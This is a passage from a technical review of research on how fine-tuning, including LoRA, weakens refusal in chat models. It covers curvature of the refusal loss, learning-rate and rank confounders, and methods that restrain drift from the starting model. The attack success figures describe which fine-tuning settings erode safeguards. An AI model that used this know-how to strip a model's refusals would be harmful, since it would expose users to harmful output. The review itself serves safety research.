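They then fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, on seven datasets and calculated how much each update overlapped with the sharp directions of F. With full fine-tuning, this overlap was generally larger for the datasets that did more damage. For Llama, the harmfulness score (from 1 to 5) rose from 1.11 to 1.38 after training on 100 mathematics problems and to 3.65 after training on bad medical advice. The exception was a set of 100 Alpaca examples chosen for their similarity to harmful data, which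 raised the score to 3.70 even though its overlap was not unusually large.

With LoRA, the overlap and the harmfulness score had no clear relationship. Springer and colleagues suggest this may be because LoRA's intruder dimensions change which directions are sharp. The theory has its weakest support for LoRA, the kind of fine-tuning that STR was tested on.

### Whether fine-tuning changes the geometry

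Guo and colleagues made similar measurements for refusal and for an ordinary skill, answering science questions from the SciQ dataset. They used 100 examples of each and calculated the Fisher matrix separately for each part of the network. In the baseline model, the largest eigenvalue made up 49% of the sum of the top 64 for refusal and 27% for SciQ. This comparison is more informative than the refusal measurement alone, because both matrices came from the same number of examples.

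Additional safety training lowered the refusal eigenvalues by a factor of about 100 in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then multiplied the largest refusal eigenvalue in the last layer's output projection by 11.2. In a model trained on SciQ, the same fine-tuning multiplied the corresponding SciQ eigenvalue by only 1.2.

Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning breaks refusal by making this part of the network sharp again, but the loss of refusal may instead cause the sharpness. They compute their Fisher matrix from the gradients of the refusal answers, which shrink as the refusals become more probable. If the probability of a refusal token falls from 0.99 to 0.9, the squared gradient at its logit grows by a factor of 100. Losing refusal would therefore raise the measured sharpness by itself. This effect doesn't explain why the middle layers became flatter during the same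 fine-tuning, so the location of the change may still be informative.

Their experiments on the model's activations give more convincing evidence of where refusal fails. Copying the last layer's output from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the lead that refusal words had over compliant words. Without this intervention, refusal words' logits still rose through the layers of the fine-tuned model, but compliant words' logits rose more. STR's penalty doesn't directly limit that kind of change.

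#### The loss on harmful content

In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026) reach the seemingly opposite conclusion that fine-tuning preserves the geometry of the loss on harmful content. For three models, they compared the loss on each of 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning. The correlations ranged from 0.85 to 0.99, compared with −0.47 to 0.86 on code, medical and reading-comprehension data.

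They also varied the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct in two directions and measured the loss at 400 points. The pattern of curvature differed between the original and fine-tuned models by 1.46% for harmful content and 20.37% for general data, measured as 1 minus the absolute correlation between the two patterns.

A correlation does not detect changes that affect every point equally. If fine-tuning lowered the loss on every harmful example by the same amount, the correlation would be 1 even though the model had become more likely to produce all of them. If fine-tuning doubled the curvature everywhere, the structural difference would be zero. So these results are compatible with an elevenfold increase in sharpness. The two papers also measure different losses, since Guo and colleagues use the loss on refusals.

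Bach and colleagues use the preserved geometry to restore safety. Their method raises the loss on harmful text and uses an estimate of the curvature to avoid directions that would damage performance on the new task. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, Guo and colleagues used only ten safety examples to bring attack success back to zero, so such a repair is plausible whether or not refusal occupies its own region.

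### Whether safety has directions of its own

Bach and colleagues also suggest that safety occupies a functionally distinct region of the loss landscape. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested a related idea on five Llama and Qwen models and found no such separation. They subtracted a pretrained model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and used singular value decomposition to find the main directions of the difference. If these directions encoded safety, harmful fine-tuning should depend on them more than useful fine-tuning.

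They fine-tuned the models on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful examples, then kept only the part of each update that lay in the main directions. This made the mathematics training more useful and the harmful training more harmful than keeping random directions that contained an equal share of the update, though the differences could be small. In Llama-3.2-1B, keeping three quarters of the directions gave a harmfulness score of 3.66 out of 5 for the main directions and about 3.55 for the two random controls.

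Removing the main directions didn't isolate the harm either. In models trained on a mixture with 20% harmful data, removing them reduced harmfulness about as much as removing random directions did, but lowered mathematical accuracy more. Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the updates from useful, harmful and safety training, and the harmful and safety updates were never the most similar pair.

This is good evidence against defences that try to isolate a safety subspace. It is weaker evidence against the theory of Springer and colleagues, whose directions come from the curvature of the refusal loss instead of a difference in weights. Their theory also requires only that refusal be sensitive to a few directions, and other abilities could be sensitive to the same ones.

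The negative result is mildly encouraging for the idea of a shared mechanism. Ponkshe and colleagues interpret the main directions as those along which any update strongly affects behaviour. If the fine-tuning loss were also sharp along these directions, limiting updates along them could both stabilize training and protect refusal. But Ponkshe and colleagues did not measure the curvature of either loss.

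### Two losses and two directions

The limit on step size and the fragility of refusal depend on different curvatures. The step-size limit depends on the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the training loss, including any penalty and Adam's rescaling. The damage to refusal depends on the curvature of the refusal loss on harmful prompts, along the direction in which fine-tuning moves the model. It also depends on how far the model moves and whether the refusal loss already slopes in that direction.

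In the earlier example with a task loss of ½(10u² + v²), the weight u sets the step-size limit. If refusal depends on v, a penalty on a logit that also depends on v will protect refusal but leave the limit at exactly 0.2. A constraint can therefore improve safety without improving stability.

No study appears to have measured both curvatures in the same fine-tuning run. Guo and colleagues come closest, but they measured the curvature for SciQ instead of the Alpaca data used in fine-tuning, and they did not look for the largest stable step. Kalra and colleagues have a suitable tool, relative critical sharpness, which finds how large an update computed for one loss can be before another loss rises. They used it to choose a mixture of mathematics and general text for OLMo-2 7B and arrived at about 70% general text, close to the 60% that worked best when they trained the model.

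Researchers could run the same search on the refusal loss, using updates from plain LoRA and from STR. If an update raises the refusal loss from the first increment, the critical rate is zero and gives no information about curvature, so they would have to fit the slope and the curvature separately.

An experiment by Guo and colleagues gives an indirect answer. They fine-tuned models with ASAM, a version of sharpness-aware minimization that adapts to the size of the weights. If training toward a flatter loss protected refusal and general knowledge in the same way, the benefits for both should rise and fall together.

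| Model and number of Alpaca examples | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, ASAM | MMLU, ordinary | MMLU, ASAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 100 | 75.4% | 63.3% | 55.0% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 5,000 | 71.2% | 68.5% | 28.0% | 35.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 100 | 63.6% | 32.7% | 69.7% | 73.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 5,000 | 57.9% | 60.3% | 50.6% | 61.9% |

With 100 examples, ASAM improved both MMLU scores and refusal. With 5,000, its advantage on MMLU was larger, but its advantage on refusal had almost disappeared for Llama and reversed for Qwen. The results are averages over only two seeds, and the ASAM runs used half the batch size, so they took twice as many steps. In addition, MMLU measures retained knowledge, not training stability. Even so, one benefit grew with the dataset while the other shrank, which is hard to reconcile with a single curvature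 controlling both.

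## Learning rate and LoRA rank as confounders of the stability gain

Training can exceed its step-size limit because the loss is sharp or because the steps are long. With LoRA, a higher rank can lengthen the steps at the same learning rate. Bach and Tran don't report retuning the learning rate for each rank, so plain LoRA may have collapsed at ranks 32 and 64 only because its steps had become too long.

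### How rank changes the size of an update

LoRA adds s × BAx to a layer's output, where s is the scaling factor α/r. Each of the r columns of B contributes to every number in that output. A higher rank therefore adds more contributions, but whether their sum grows depends on s.

Suppose that Adam moves every entry of A and B by about η in each step, and that the entries of the input x are around 1 in size. B starts at zero, so the first step changes only B. After that, A moves too. On a repeated example, the moves in A line up with the signs of x, so they change each of the r entries of Ax by about ηn, where n is the length of x. B's next move multiplies each of these changes by η, and the r results add up. The largest part of the change in the output is therefore about

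s × r × n × η²

*Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* derives how the learning rate should scale with rank for a simplified version of Adam, with one training example and one trainable layer. To keep the change from training the same size as the rank r grows, the learning rate η has to be proportional to 1/√(s × r), where s is the LoRA scaling factor. The best learning rate therefore falls as 1/√r when s is constant, but doesn't depend on the rank when s is proportional to 1/r.

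The table applies this rule to a move from rank 16 to rank 64, assuming that the best rate at rank 16 is 0.0002.

| Scaling factor | Best rate, rank 16 | Best rate, rank 32 | Best rate, rank 64 | Update at rank 64 if the rate stays at 0.0002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0002 | 0.00014 | 0.0001 | 4 times as large |
| Proportional to 1/√r | 0.0002 | 0.00017 | 0.00014 | 2 times as large |
| Proportional to 1/r | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | Unchanged |

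Learning-rate sweeps on Llama-3.2-1B in the same paper followed this pattern. With a constant scaling factor, the best rate fell as the rank rose. With a factor of 1/r, the best rate stayed roughly the same across ranks, but the stable range was narrow, and rates slightly above the best one made training diverge. Reversing the usual starting values, so that B is random and A is zero, also made the best rate independent of rank, even with a constant factor.

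### What tuning does to reported differences

Lee and colleagues tested plain LoRA and nine variants at up to 16 learning rates per method, each about 1.8 times the previous one. Five of the variants change the starting values of the matrices A and B, three (including DoRA) change the form of the update, and one changes the optimizer. The scaling factor was always 1.

They compared all ten methods by training Qwen3-0.6B on mathematics at rank 128, with three runs per setting. With each method at its best learning rate, the best method beat the worst by only 0.84 points, even though two variants needed rates about 18 times lower than plain LoRA's. They also compared all ten on Gemma-3-1B, using commonsense questions. Their other experiments on models larger than Qwen3-0.6B covered at most five methods, and in the main comparisons the gap between best and worst ranged from 0.4 to 1.8 points.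 The evidence that the methods reach nearly equal peaks on larger models therefore comes mainly from those five.

Their results for Gemma-3-1B show how much the learning rate alone can affect accuracy. The table gives accuracy on mathematics at rank 128, averaged over three runs. PiSSA is a LoRA variant that initializes A and B from the strongest directions of the original weight matrix.

| Learning rate | Plain LoRA, batch of 16 | PiSSA, batch of 16 | Plain LoRA, batch of 128 |
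|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 11.2% | 16.1% | 7.0% |
| 0.00011 | 18.4% | 20.6% | 13.7% |
| 0.0002 | 20.0% | 19.1% | 15.9% |
| 0.00063 | 18.0% | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| 0.0011 | 11.7% | 8.4% | 20.3% |
| 0.002 | 1.5% | 4.7% | 17.0% |
| 0.0036 | 1.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

With a batch size of 16 and the same model, data and rank, plain LoRA lost more than nine tenths of its accuracy when the learning rate rose from 0.0002 to 0.002. PiSSA was almost five points better than plain LoRA at 0.00002 and almost five points worse at 0.00063, so a comparison at a single rate could have favored either method. The best rate also depends on the batch size. Plain LoRA did best at 0.0011 with a batch size of 128, but the same rate lowered its accuracy by more than eight points with a batch size of 16.

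Results vary much more between runs near the point of collapse. With a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.002, DoRA averaged 12.9% over three runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, compared with less than one point at its three best learning rates. In one unstable setting for Qwen3-0.6B, plain LoRA's standard deviation was 26 points. A single run near collapse can therefore look stable or collapsed depending on the seed. This could explain why plain LoRA did worse at rank 32 than at rank 64 in the STR experiments, even if its learning rate was too high at both ranks.

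Such problems would have gone unnoticed in most earlier papers. Of the 64 that Lee and colleagues reviewed, 46 did not tune the learning rate for plain LoRA, where tuning means trying at least three values. Only one tuned all three of learning rate, batch size and rank. *DoRA*, the source of the STR experiments' settings, is among the 46.

*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, an independent 2026 survey, supports the same conclusion for one model size and a fixed rank. According to Lee and colleagues' summary of the survey, plain LoRA matched or beat most of its variants once the learning rate was tuned.

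#### The curvature explanation

Lee and colleagues attribute the differences in best learning rate to curvature. They estimated the largest Hessian eigenvalue of each layer's LoRA weights before training, for the variants with different starting values. In Qwen3-0.6B's query matrices, PiSSA's eigenvalue was typically about ten times plain LoRA's, and its best learning rate was ten times lower. Two other variants had eigenvalues up to 100 times larger, but their best rates were only 18 times lower. Higher curvature therefore went with a lower best rate, but not in strict inverse proportion. However, they measured the ordinary Hessian, while the step-size limit for their optimizer, AdamW, depends on the rescaled one.

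This explanation can't account for an advantage of STR over plain LoRA. Both methods start from the same weights, and the STR penalty can only add curvature there, so STR should, if anything, need a lower learning rate than plain LoRA.

### Collapse when the rank rises and the rate doesn't

Lee and colleagues also tuned the learning rate at several ranks for the pretrained Llama-2-7B. They trained it on 100,000 mathematics problems in batches of 16. The table gives plain LoRA's accuracy.

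| Learning rate | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 30.7% | 33.7% | 35.9% |
| 0.00036 | 32.2% | 33.8% | 35.1% |
| 0.00063 | 32.9% | 34.2% | 27.4% |
| 0.0011 | 32.0% | 27.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.002 | 27.7% | 1.3% | 0.0% |

At a learning rate of 0.0011, accuracy falls from 32.0% at rank 8 to 1.0% at rank 128. Testing only that rate would make LoRA look unstable at high ranks. With the best rate for each rank, accuracy instead rises from 32.9% to 35.9%. The best rate at rank 128 is about a third of that at rank 8. The scaling rule predicts a quarter, and the closest rate to that on the grid is 0.0002.

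A similar collapse has occurred on the benchmark that Bach and Tran used. In *AQLoRA*, Islam (2026) trained several small models on Commonsense170K and scored them on the same eight test sets. The runs in the table below used a learning rate of 0.0003 and stored most of the frozen weights in four bits to save memory. Random guessing would score about 35% on these tests.

| Model | Method | Rank 8 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 |
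|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 | Plain LoRA | 74.8% | 75.2% | 75.9% |
| phi-1.5 | rsLoRA | 75.3% | 73.9% | 37.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Plain LoRA | 71.9% | 69.9% | 37.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | rsLoRA | 66.6% | 37.4% | 36.9% |

rsLoRA is a variant that divides α by the square root of the rank instead of the rank itself. Islam set α to twice the rank, which gives plain LoRA a constant factor of 2. With rsLoRA, the factor grows from 5.7 at rank 8 to 11.3 at rank 32. According to the formula above, this makes an update at a fixed learning rate eight times as large at rank 32 as at rank 8. rsLoRA was the best of the four-bit methods on phi-1.5 at rank 8 and fell to chance at rank 32.

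For rsLoRA on phi-1.5, evaluation loss rose only from 0.103 at rank 16 to 0.108 at rank 32, even though accuracy had collapsed at rank 32. This may be because evaluation loss measures how well a model predicts each token given the correct preceding text, while accuracy here depended on answers the model wrote itself. Given this result, a normal loss curve for plain LoRA on Commonsense-15k would not have ruled out a failed run.

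Plain LoRA's result on Llama-3.2-1B is the closest published parallel to the collapse in the STR experiments, because it involves the same tests, a constant factor and a fixed learning rate. But Islam ran rank 32 with only one seed and didn't try a lower learning rate, so we can't tell from this experiment whether one would have prevented the failure. LoftQ, which differs from plain LoRA only in its starting values, scored 63.2% at rank 32 on the same model, and Islam has no explanation for this.

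### Whether this explains the collapse on Commonsense-15k

Bach and Tran don't give a learning rate for Commonsense-15k. If they followed the *DoRA* recipe exactly, they used 0.0002 and made three passes over the data. Lee and colleagues report that *DoRA* sets α to twice the rank, which gives a scaling factor of 2 at every rank. If Bach and Tran copied all these settings, the update at rank 64 was about four times as large as at rank 16.

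These settings make it plausible that the learning rate was too high, especially for DoRA. DoRA's accuracy fell with every increase in rank in the sequential experiment, which would happen if a fixed learning rate became less suitable as the rank grew.

The case is weaker for plain LoRA because a learning rate of 0.0002 doesn't look too high for it. In the formula, doubling the scaling factor has the same effect as doubling the rank, so rank 64 with a factor of 2 is comparable to rank 128 with a factor of 1. In the mathematics experiment, 0.0002 was the best rate for Llama-2-7B at rank 128 with a factor of 1.

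*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026), a much larger study, points the same way. It swept learning rates for nine models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on four datasets from companies, using rank 64 and a scaling factor of 0.5. The best LoRA rate was about 0.001 at every model size, and all the unstable runs used the highest rate tested, 0.003. Converting the best rate to a scaling factor of 2 gives 0.0005, which is still well above 0.0002.

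Plain LoRA also did best at rank 256 in the sequential experiment, although the inherited settings would make updates at that rank eight times as large as at rank 32. Training for only one pass over each task may have helped.

These comparisons are rough. Commonsense-15k has very short answers, and O'Neill and colleagues found slightly lower best learning rates on datasets with fewer answer tokens per example. Lee and colleagues found that the best rate also falls with more training data. Neither effect was large; in the second, the best rate fell by a factor of about three as the data grew from 5,000 to 395,000 examples.

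Bach and Tran may also have used a higher learning rate than *DoRA* did. They report a rate of 0.0005 at rank 8 for their PureBad experiment. If they used the same rate on Commonsense-15k, the closest settings for rank 64 in the Llama-2-7B table are the rank-128 settings that gave 35.1% and 27.4%. Plain LoRA could then have been so close to collapse that the outcome depended on the seed.

The rank results in *DoRA* are inconclusive. Lee and colleagues cite them as an example of a fixed learning rate hiding the benefit of a higher rank. That may explain plain LoRA's drop between ranks 32 and 64, but plain LoRA also scored only about 40% at ranks 4 and 8. With a constant factor, the learning rate is less likely to be too high at lower ranks, so an excessive rate probably didn't cause those failures.

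The only tuned results on Commonsense-15k appear to be from Lee and colleagues, who trained Gemma-3-1B on it at rank 4. All ten methods peaked at about 37%. Guessing would score nearly as much, so the experiment had little chance of revealing a difference, and the similar scores are only weak evidence that the methods are equivalent. No published study appears to have tuned plain LoRA for Llama-2-7b-chat on this dataset.

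A fixed learning rate is a good explanation for DoRA's failures at high ranks. For plain LoRA, it is one of several plausible explanations, and whether it holds depends on settings that Bach and Tran didn't report.

### A collapse that larger batches didn't cure

High-rank LoRA can also fail where the scaling rule predicts no problem. Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, used GRPO to train the pretrained Qwen3 8B on difficult mathematics problems. They fixed α at 32, so the scaling factor fell as 1/r and the best learning rate should have stayed the same across ranks. Accuracy was 79.3% at rank 1, 73.1% at rank 64, 4.7% at rank 128 and 2.3% at rank 256.

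Larger batches made training less stable. They should have helped if the learning rate had simply been too high, since they raised the workable rate in the Gemma experiment. Rank 64 worked with a batch of 64 but collapsed with batches of 128 and 256, and rank 256 failed at every batch size. Both results held for two seeds. Sampling more answers per prompt didn't make rank 256 work either.

However, every run made a single pass over the data, so quadrupling the batch size cut the number of updates from 674 to 168. The batch experiments also kept the other settings fixed, so they didn't test whether a lower learning rate would have prevented the collapse. The narrow stable range that comes with a factor of 1/r could have contributed to the collapse, since a small mismatch between learning rate and rank could then cause a failure.

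Kazakov and Javat suggest that the structure of the update matters as well as its size. In the collapsed runs, most of the update lay in a few directions, while DoRA's updates were spread more evenly. They found DoRA stable over a wider range of settings than plain LoRA, the opposite of the result in the STR experiments. But they tested DoRA only up to rank 64, so they did not compare the two methods directly at the ranks where plain LoRA failed with a batch size of 64.

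This weakens the assumption that every collapse at high rank comes from too high a learning rate, though reinforcement learning differs too much from supervised fine-tuning for it to be direct evidence about Commonsense-15k. A constraint that prevented a collapse with another cause could be doing something that tuning the learning rate can't.

### A wider range of workable rates or a higher peak

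A method can improve on plain LoRA in two ways that look identical at a single learning rate. It can be more accurate when both methods use their best rates, or it can work over a wider range of rates without being more accurate at its best rate.

Comparing methods at a single learning rate can be misleading. When Lee and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on mathematics at rank 128 with a batch size of 128, PiSSA scored 27.8% at a learning rate of 0.0011, while plain LoRA scored zero. PiSSA led there because it tolerated the high rate better. When each method used its best rate, plain LoRA scored slightly higher, at 35.7% against 35.3%.

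STR's 16-point advantage at ranks 32 and 64 could be of the same kind. The gap is smaller when each method is compared at its best rank. STR averaged 70.8% on Commonsense-15k at rank 64, against 66.8% for plain LoRA and 68.3% for DoRA, both at rank 16. The remaining lead of 2.5 to 4 points comes from single runs, and only STR had a setting chosen by validation. Tuning could also raise plain LoRA's score at rank 64, since accuracy rose with rank in the tuned mathematics experiments. The published results are therefore evidence that STR works at settings where plain LoRA fails, but not that its best accuracy is higher.

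If STR does increase tolerance, it could do so by pulling the model back later in training, after several steps have moved the safety tokens' logits in the same direction. It probably doesn't work just by shortening each step. Adam rescales the gradient, so adding a penalty mainly changes a step's direction and leaves its length at roughly η per weight. The penalty is also zero at the start of training, when the two methods take the same first step.

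Tolerance to the learning rate is useful in practice because many users never tune it, and a sweep over seven rates takes seven training runs. A single run with STR uses much less compute than the sweep, but this advantage disappears if λ needs as much tuning as the learning rate.

There may be easier ways to avoid the problem. O'Neill and colleagues found that using a learning rate of 0.001 for every model and dataset, with a suitable scaling factor, raised the loss by less than 0.01 compared with tuning each case. Choosing rank 32 instead of 64 raised it by at most 0.003. A user with a good default learning rate and a moderate rank would have little need for extra tolerance.

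Whether STR widens the range of workable learning rates or raises the best achievable accuracy also matters for the question of a shared mechanism. If tuning alone restored plain LoRA's accuracy, STR would improve accuracy only at badly chosen learning rates. Its benefit for refusal appeared on Alpaca, where plain LoRA fitted the data well, so that benefit might survive tuning. If it did, the two benefits would depend on different conditions, and a shared mechanism would be harder to defend. If a lower learning rate also restored refusal, update size would be a stronger candidate for a common cause. None of the learning-rate sweeps described here measured refusal.

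A sweep on Commonsense-15k could distinguish the two kinds of gain. It would train plain LoRA and STR at ranks 16, 32 and 64, with learning rates from about 0.00002 to 0.001 and at least three seeds near any point of collapse. If plain LoRA recovered at rank 32 with a learning rate of 0.0001 and reached the same peak as STR, the reported gain would be in tolerance. If STR stayed several points ahead at every rank with both methods at their best learning rates, poor learning-rate tuning could not explain its advantage. Repeating the sweep on Alpaca, where plain LoRA lost refusals, would show whether the safety benefit depends on the learning rate in the same way.

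## Distance from the starting model as a common cause

A high learning rate or a high LoRA rank usually moves a model further from its starting point. STR may help simply because it limits that movement. The starting model refuses harmful requests and writes coherent answers, so a fine-tuned model that stays close to it should keep both abilities. If this explains why STR helps, the choice of "I" and "cannot" hardly matters, and a lower learning rate or a penalty on weight changes should preserve both abilities too.

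### Three kinds of distance

Distance can mean the change in a model's weights, in its logits or in its output probabilities. Weight distance is usually the square root of the summed squared changes in the weights. Logit distance, which STR penalizes for a few tokens, is the summed squared change in the logits. Output distance is usually the KL divergence from the starting model's predictions, averaged over a set of prompts.

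These distances can rank the same changes differently. For small weight changes, the Fisher formula that Springer and colleagues applied to refusal also gives the KL divergence, so a longer change in a flat direction can affect the outputs less than a shorter one in a sharp direction. Adding the same constant to all of the starting model's logits increases the logit distance but not the KL divergence.

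Only output distance gives a guarantee about refusal. Suppose the KL divergence between two models' distributions over whole answers to a prompt is D. By Pinsker's inequality, the models' chances of refusing that prompt differ by at most √(D/2), which is ten percentage points when D = 0.02. But the guarantee is useful only for prompts where D is small, and STR restrains the model only on the training text.

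The same inequality also limits learning. If the starting model gets 50% of a set of questions right, fine-tuning can't raise that to 70% unless D averages at least 0.08 on those questions. So a useful restraint has to let the fine-tuned model move away from the starting model on the new task while keeping it close on harmful prompts.

### Gentler training and averaged weights

In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue that poor optimization causes much of the safety loss that earlier researchers blamed on fine-tuning itself. They fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, a set of about 14,400 ordinary instructions and answers. With default settings from Qi and colleagues, the attack success rate was 16.0%, meaning that the model answered that share of 520 harmful prompts without using a refusal keyword.

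They then tried learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00005, batch sizes from 16 to 256, and up to 20 steps of gradient accumulation. Gradient accumulation sums the gradients from several batches before updating the weights, so it works much like a larger batch. Since gentler settings also slow learning, they trained some of those models for more passes over the data. The best combination cut attack success to 4.6%, or 24 unsafe answers instead of 83.

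Their own method went further by keeping a running average of the weights:

θ̄ₜ = η θ̄ₜ₋₁ + (1 − η) θₜ

Here θₜ is the model after step t, θ̄ₜ is the average, and η is the share of the old average that each step keeps. This averaging reduced attack success to 2.7%. Neither method used any safety data.

The table compares these models with three other restraints. MT-Bench, scored by GPT-4o, tests instruction following, and TruthfulQA tests factual accuracy. The harmless prompts come from WildJailbreak, a safety dataset.

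| Training on Dolly | Attack success | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Harmless prompts | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 16.0% | 4.46 | 80.5% | 32.6% |
| Best-tuned settings | 4.6% | 4.89 | 74.8% | 37.2% |
| Weight averaging | 2.7% | 4.33 | 80.0% | 49.4% |
| LoRA | 3.7% | – | 73.3% | 42.8% |
| Gradient clipping (a cap on gradient size) | 9.6% | – | 73.3% | 37.3% |
| Squared penalty on weight changes | 14.4% | 3.81 | – | – |

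On Alpaca, tuning lowered attack success from 18.5% to 8.1%, and averaging lowered it to 3.1%.

Keyword scores can be unreliable. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, found that a keyword list with straight apostrophes missed refusals written with curly ones, which had inflated the attack success rate of Llama 3.2 1B several-fold. Kim and colleagues used that model in some experiments, but their main result doesn't depend on keywords alone. The average harmfulness score that GPT-4o gave the Dolly models, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 1.59 to 1.34 with tuning and to 1.02 with averaging.

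#### Whether the safer models were equally useful

The tuned model had a higher MT-Bench score than the default model on Dolly, but a lower one on Alpaca (4.67 versus 4.98). Both differences could be noise. The paper gives two MT-Bench scores for the Dolly model with 16.0% attack success, 4.46 and 3.88, and the gap between them is larger than either difference.

Tuning seems to have lowered scores on harmless prompts. Llama's fell by 5.7 points, which is only 12 prompts if the test had 210, as the percentages suggest. But Qwen2.5-3B's also fell, from 88.6% to 80.0%, and Phi-3's from 82.9% to 77.6%. WildJailbreak's harmless prompts are written to look like attacks, so part of the safety gain may come from the models refusing more of everything. Weight averaging mostly avoided these drops, lowering scores by 0.5 to 4.3 points.

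A bigger problem is that none of these tests measures how well a model learned from Dolly. The starting model could already follow instructions, so a model that barely changed during fine-tuning might score well on all of them. Loss on held-out Dolly examples would have been a better check. The claim of similar utility therefore roughly holds for general ability but is unproven for the new task.

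#### What the averaging does

The printed formula can't explain the result. With η = 0.25, the latest weights make up three quarters of the average, and the starting model's share shrinks by a factor of four at every step, to less than one millionth after ten steps. The averaged model should then be almost identical to the ordinary one, but even η = 0.01 lowered attack success to 10.2%. The value of η is also unclear, since Kim and colleagues give it as 0.1 when they describe the set-up and as 0.25 next to the same results.

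Perhaps their code mixes in the starting model's weights at every step. With η = 0.25, that would keep the model within about three steps' movement of its starting point, however long it trained. This would explain the excellent safety but also leave the model little room to learn.

Another of their experiments tests weight distance more directly by mixing the starting weights back into a fine-tuned model. An equal mixture, which halves the distance from the starting weights while keeping the same direction, brought attack success below 3%, and MT-Bench scores stayed fairly steady. Some improvement was inevitable, since mixing all the way restores the starting model, but refusal had almost fully recovered by the halfway point. That fits the sudden drop in refusal that Peng and colleagues found at the edge of the safety basin.

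The penalty on weight changes is harder to reconcile with the distance explanation. It made only a small difference to safety on Dolly and none on Alpaca, where attack success stayed at 18.5%, and it lowered MT-Bench scores on both. If any method of limiting distance from the starting model preserved safety, this one should have worked. The penalty may have been too weak to keep the model close to its starting point, but then it shouldn't have reduced utility so much.

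The choice of data also mattered. With about the same learning rate and number of steps as for Dolly and Alpaca, training on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another general instruction dataset, gave an attack success rate of zero, and 50,000 examples gave 0.2%. Long steps alone therefore can't explain the loss of refusal on Dolly and Alpaca. Output distance might explain it, because ORCA's answers come from larger chat models and are probably closer to what Llama would have written. Fraser and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuning did little harm when the answers were the model's own.

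### When small steps don't preserve refusal

A low learning rate doesn't always preserve a model's safety. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three chat models on seven tasks at learning rates of 0.00002 and 0.0002. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 became substantially less safe even at the lower rate. The higher rate damaged safety more in all three models on most tasks, but it usually gave better task accuracy, so users who tune for accuracy would tend to pick the less safe setting.

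Mistral was much less safe before fine-tuning, with an attack success rate of 65.5%, compared with 12.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 9.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In Huang and colleagues' formula, a given change in the logits affects refusal most when refusing and complying are about equally likely. If many of Mistral's refusals were that uncertain, even a small move from the starting model could greatly weaken its safety. The result is therefore compatible with the distance explanation, though it rules out a single safe distance for every model.

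Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found a similar trade-off in *Retaining by Doing*. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on correct answers that the models had written before training. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the models learned the new task but forgot a lot. At 0.00001, they forgot less but didn't reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more passes over the data.

In Paramkusham's experiments, by contrast, a fairly high learning rate did little damage. After LoRA training on medical, legal or financial data at a learning rate of 0.0002, attack success rose by an average of only 3.3 percentage points in the two safety-trained models. The largest increase was 10.3 points, for Gemma-2 2B on medical data. In most configurations, evaluation loss was almost the same across all three seeds, while attack success varied considerably more. Training runs can therefore be equally stable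 on the training task and still produce models that differ in how often they refuse.

### Holding outputs near an earlier model

Researchers have restrained models' outputs to prevent forgetting since at least 2016, when Zhizhong Li and Derek Hoiem proposed learning without forgetting. Before training on a new task, their method records the network's responses to the new examples, then penalizes changes in those responses during training. Because it uses only the new examples, it needs no data from earlier tasks. STR does much the same with three tokens, but penalizes their logits instead of the whole output distribution.

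Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, instead restrained outputs on old examples. Their method, Dark Experience Replay, stores a small random sample of past training examples along with the logits that the network produced at the time. During later training, it adds the penalty

α ‖z − h(x)‖²

where z holds the stored logits for example x, h(x) holds the current ones, and α sets the strength. They chose logits over probabilities because softmax discards information. In exact arithmetic, what it discards is the common shift, although it also squeezes the differences among very unlikely outputs to almost nothing.

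STR combines the squared logit penalty of Dark Experience Replay with the use of new data in learning without forgetting. This is a concern because the choice of data made a very large difference in Buzzega and colleagues' experiments. They split ten kinds of image into five tasks of two kinds each, trained a network on one task after another, then tested whether it could tell all ten apart. The replay methods in the table stored 500 images.

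| Method | What it preserves | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nothing | 19.6% |
| Online elastic weight consolidation | Weights that mattered for earlier tasks | 19.5% |
| Learning without forgetting | Outputs on new images | 19.6% |
| Function distance regularization | Outputs on stored images, recorded at the end of each task | 28.7% |
| Experience replay | Correct labels of stored images | 57.7% |
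| Dark Experience Replay | Logits on stored images, recorded throughout training | 70.5% |

Keeping the weights, or the outputs on new images, close to their earlier values worked no better than training without either constraint. Constraining the weights did help on an easier problem, where the tasks used the same ten digits with differently scrambled pixels. It raised accuracy from 40.7% to 75.8%, while Dark Experience Replay reached 87.3%.

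These results contradict the idea that any restraint is enough, and they make STR's success on Alpaca more surprising. The results may differ because these networks were trained from scratch on tasks with little in common, whereas a chat model uses many of the same internal mechanisms for ordinary and harmful prompts.

#### Flatter minima

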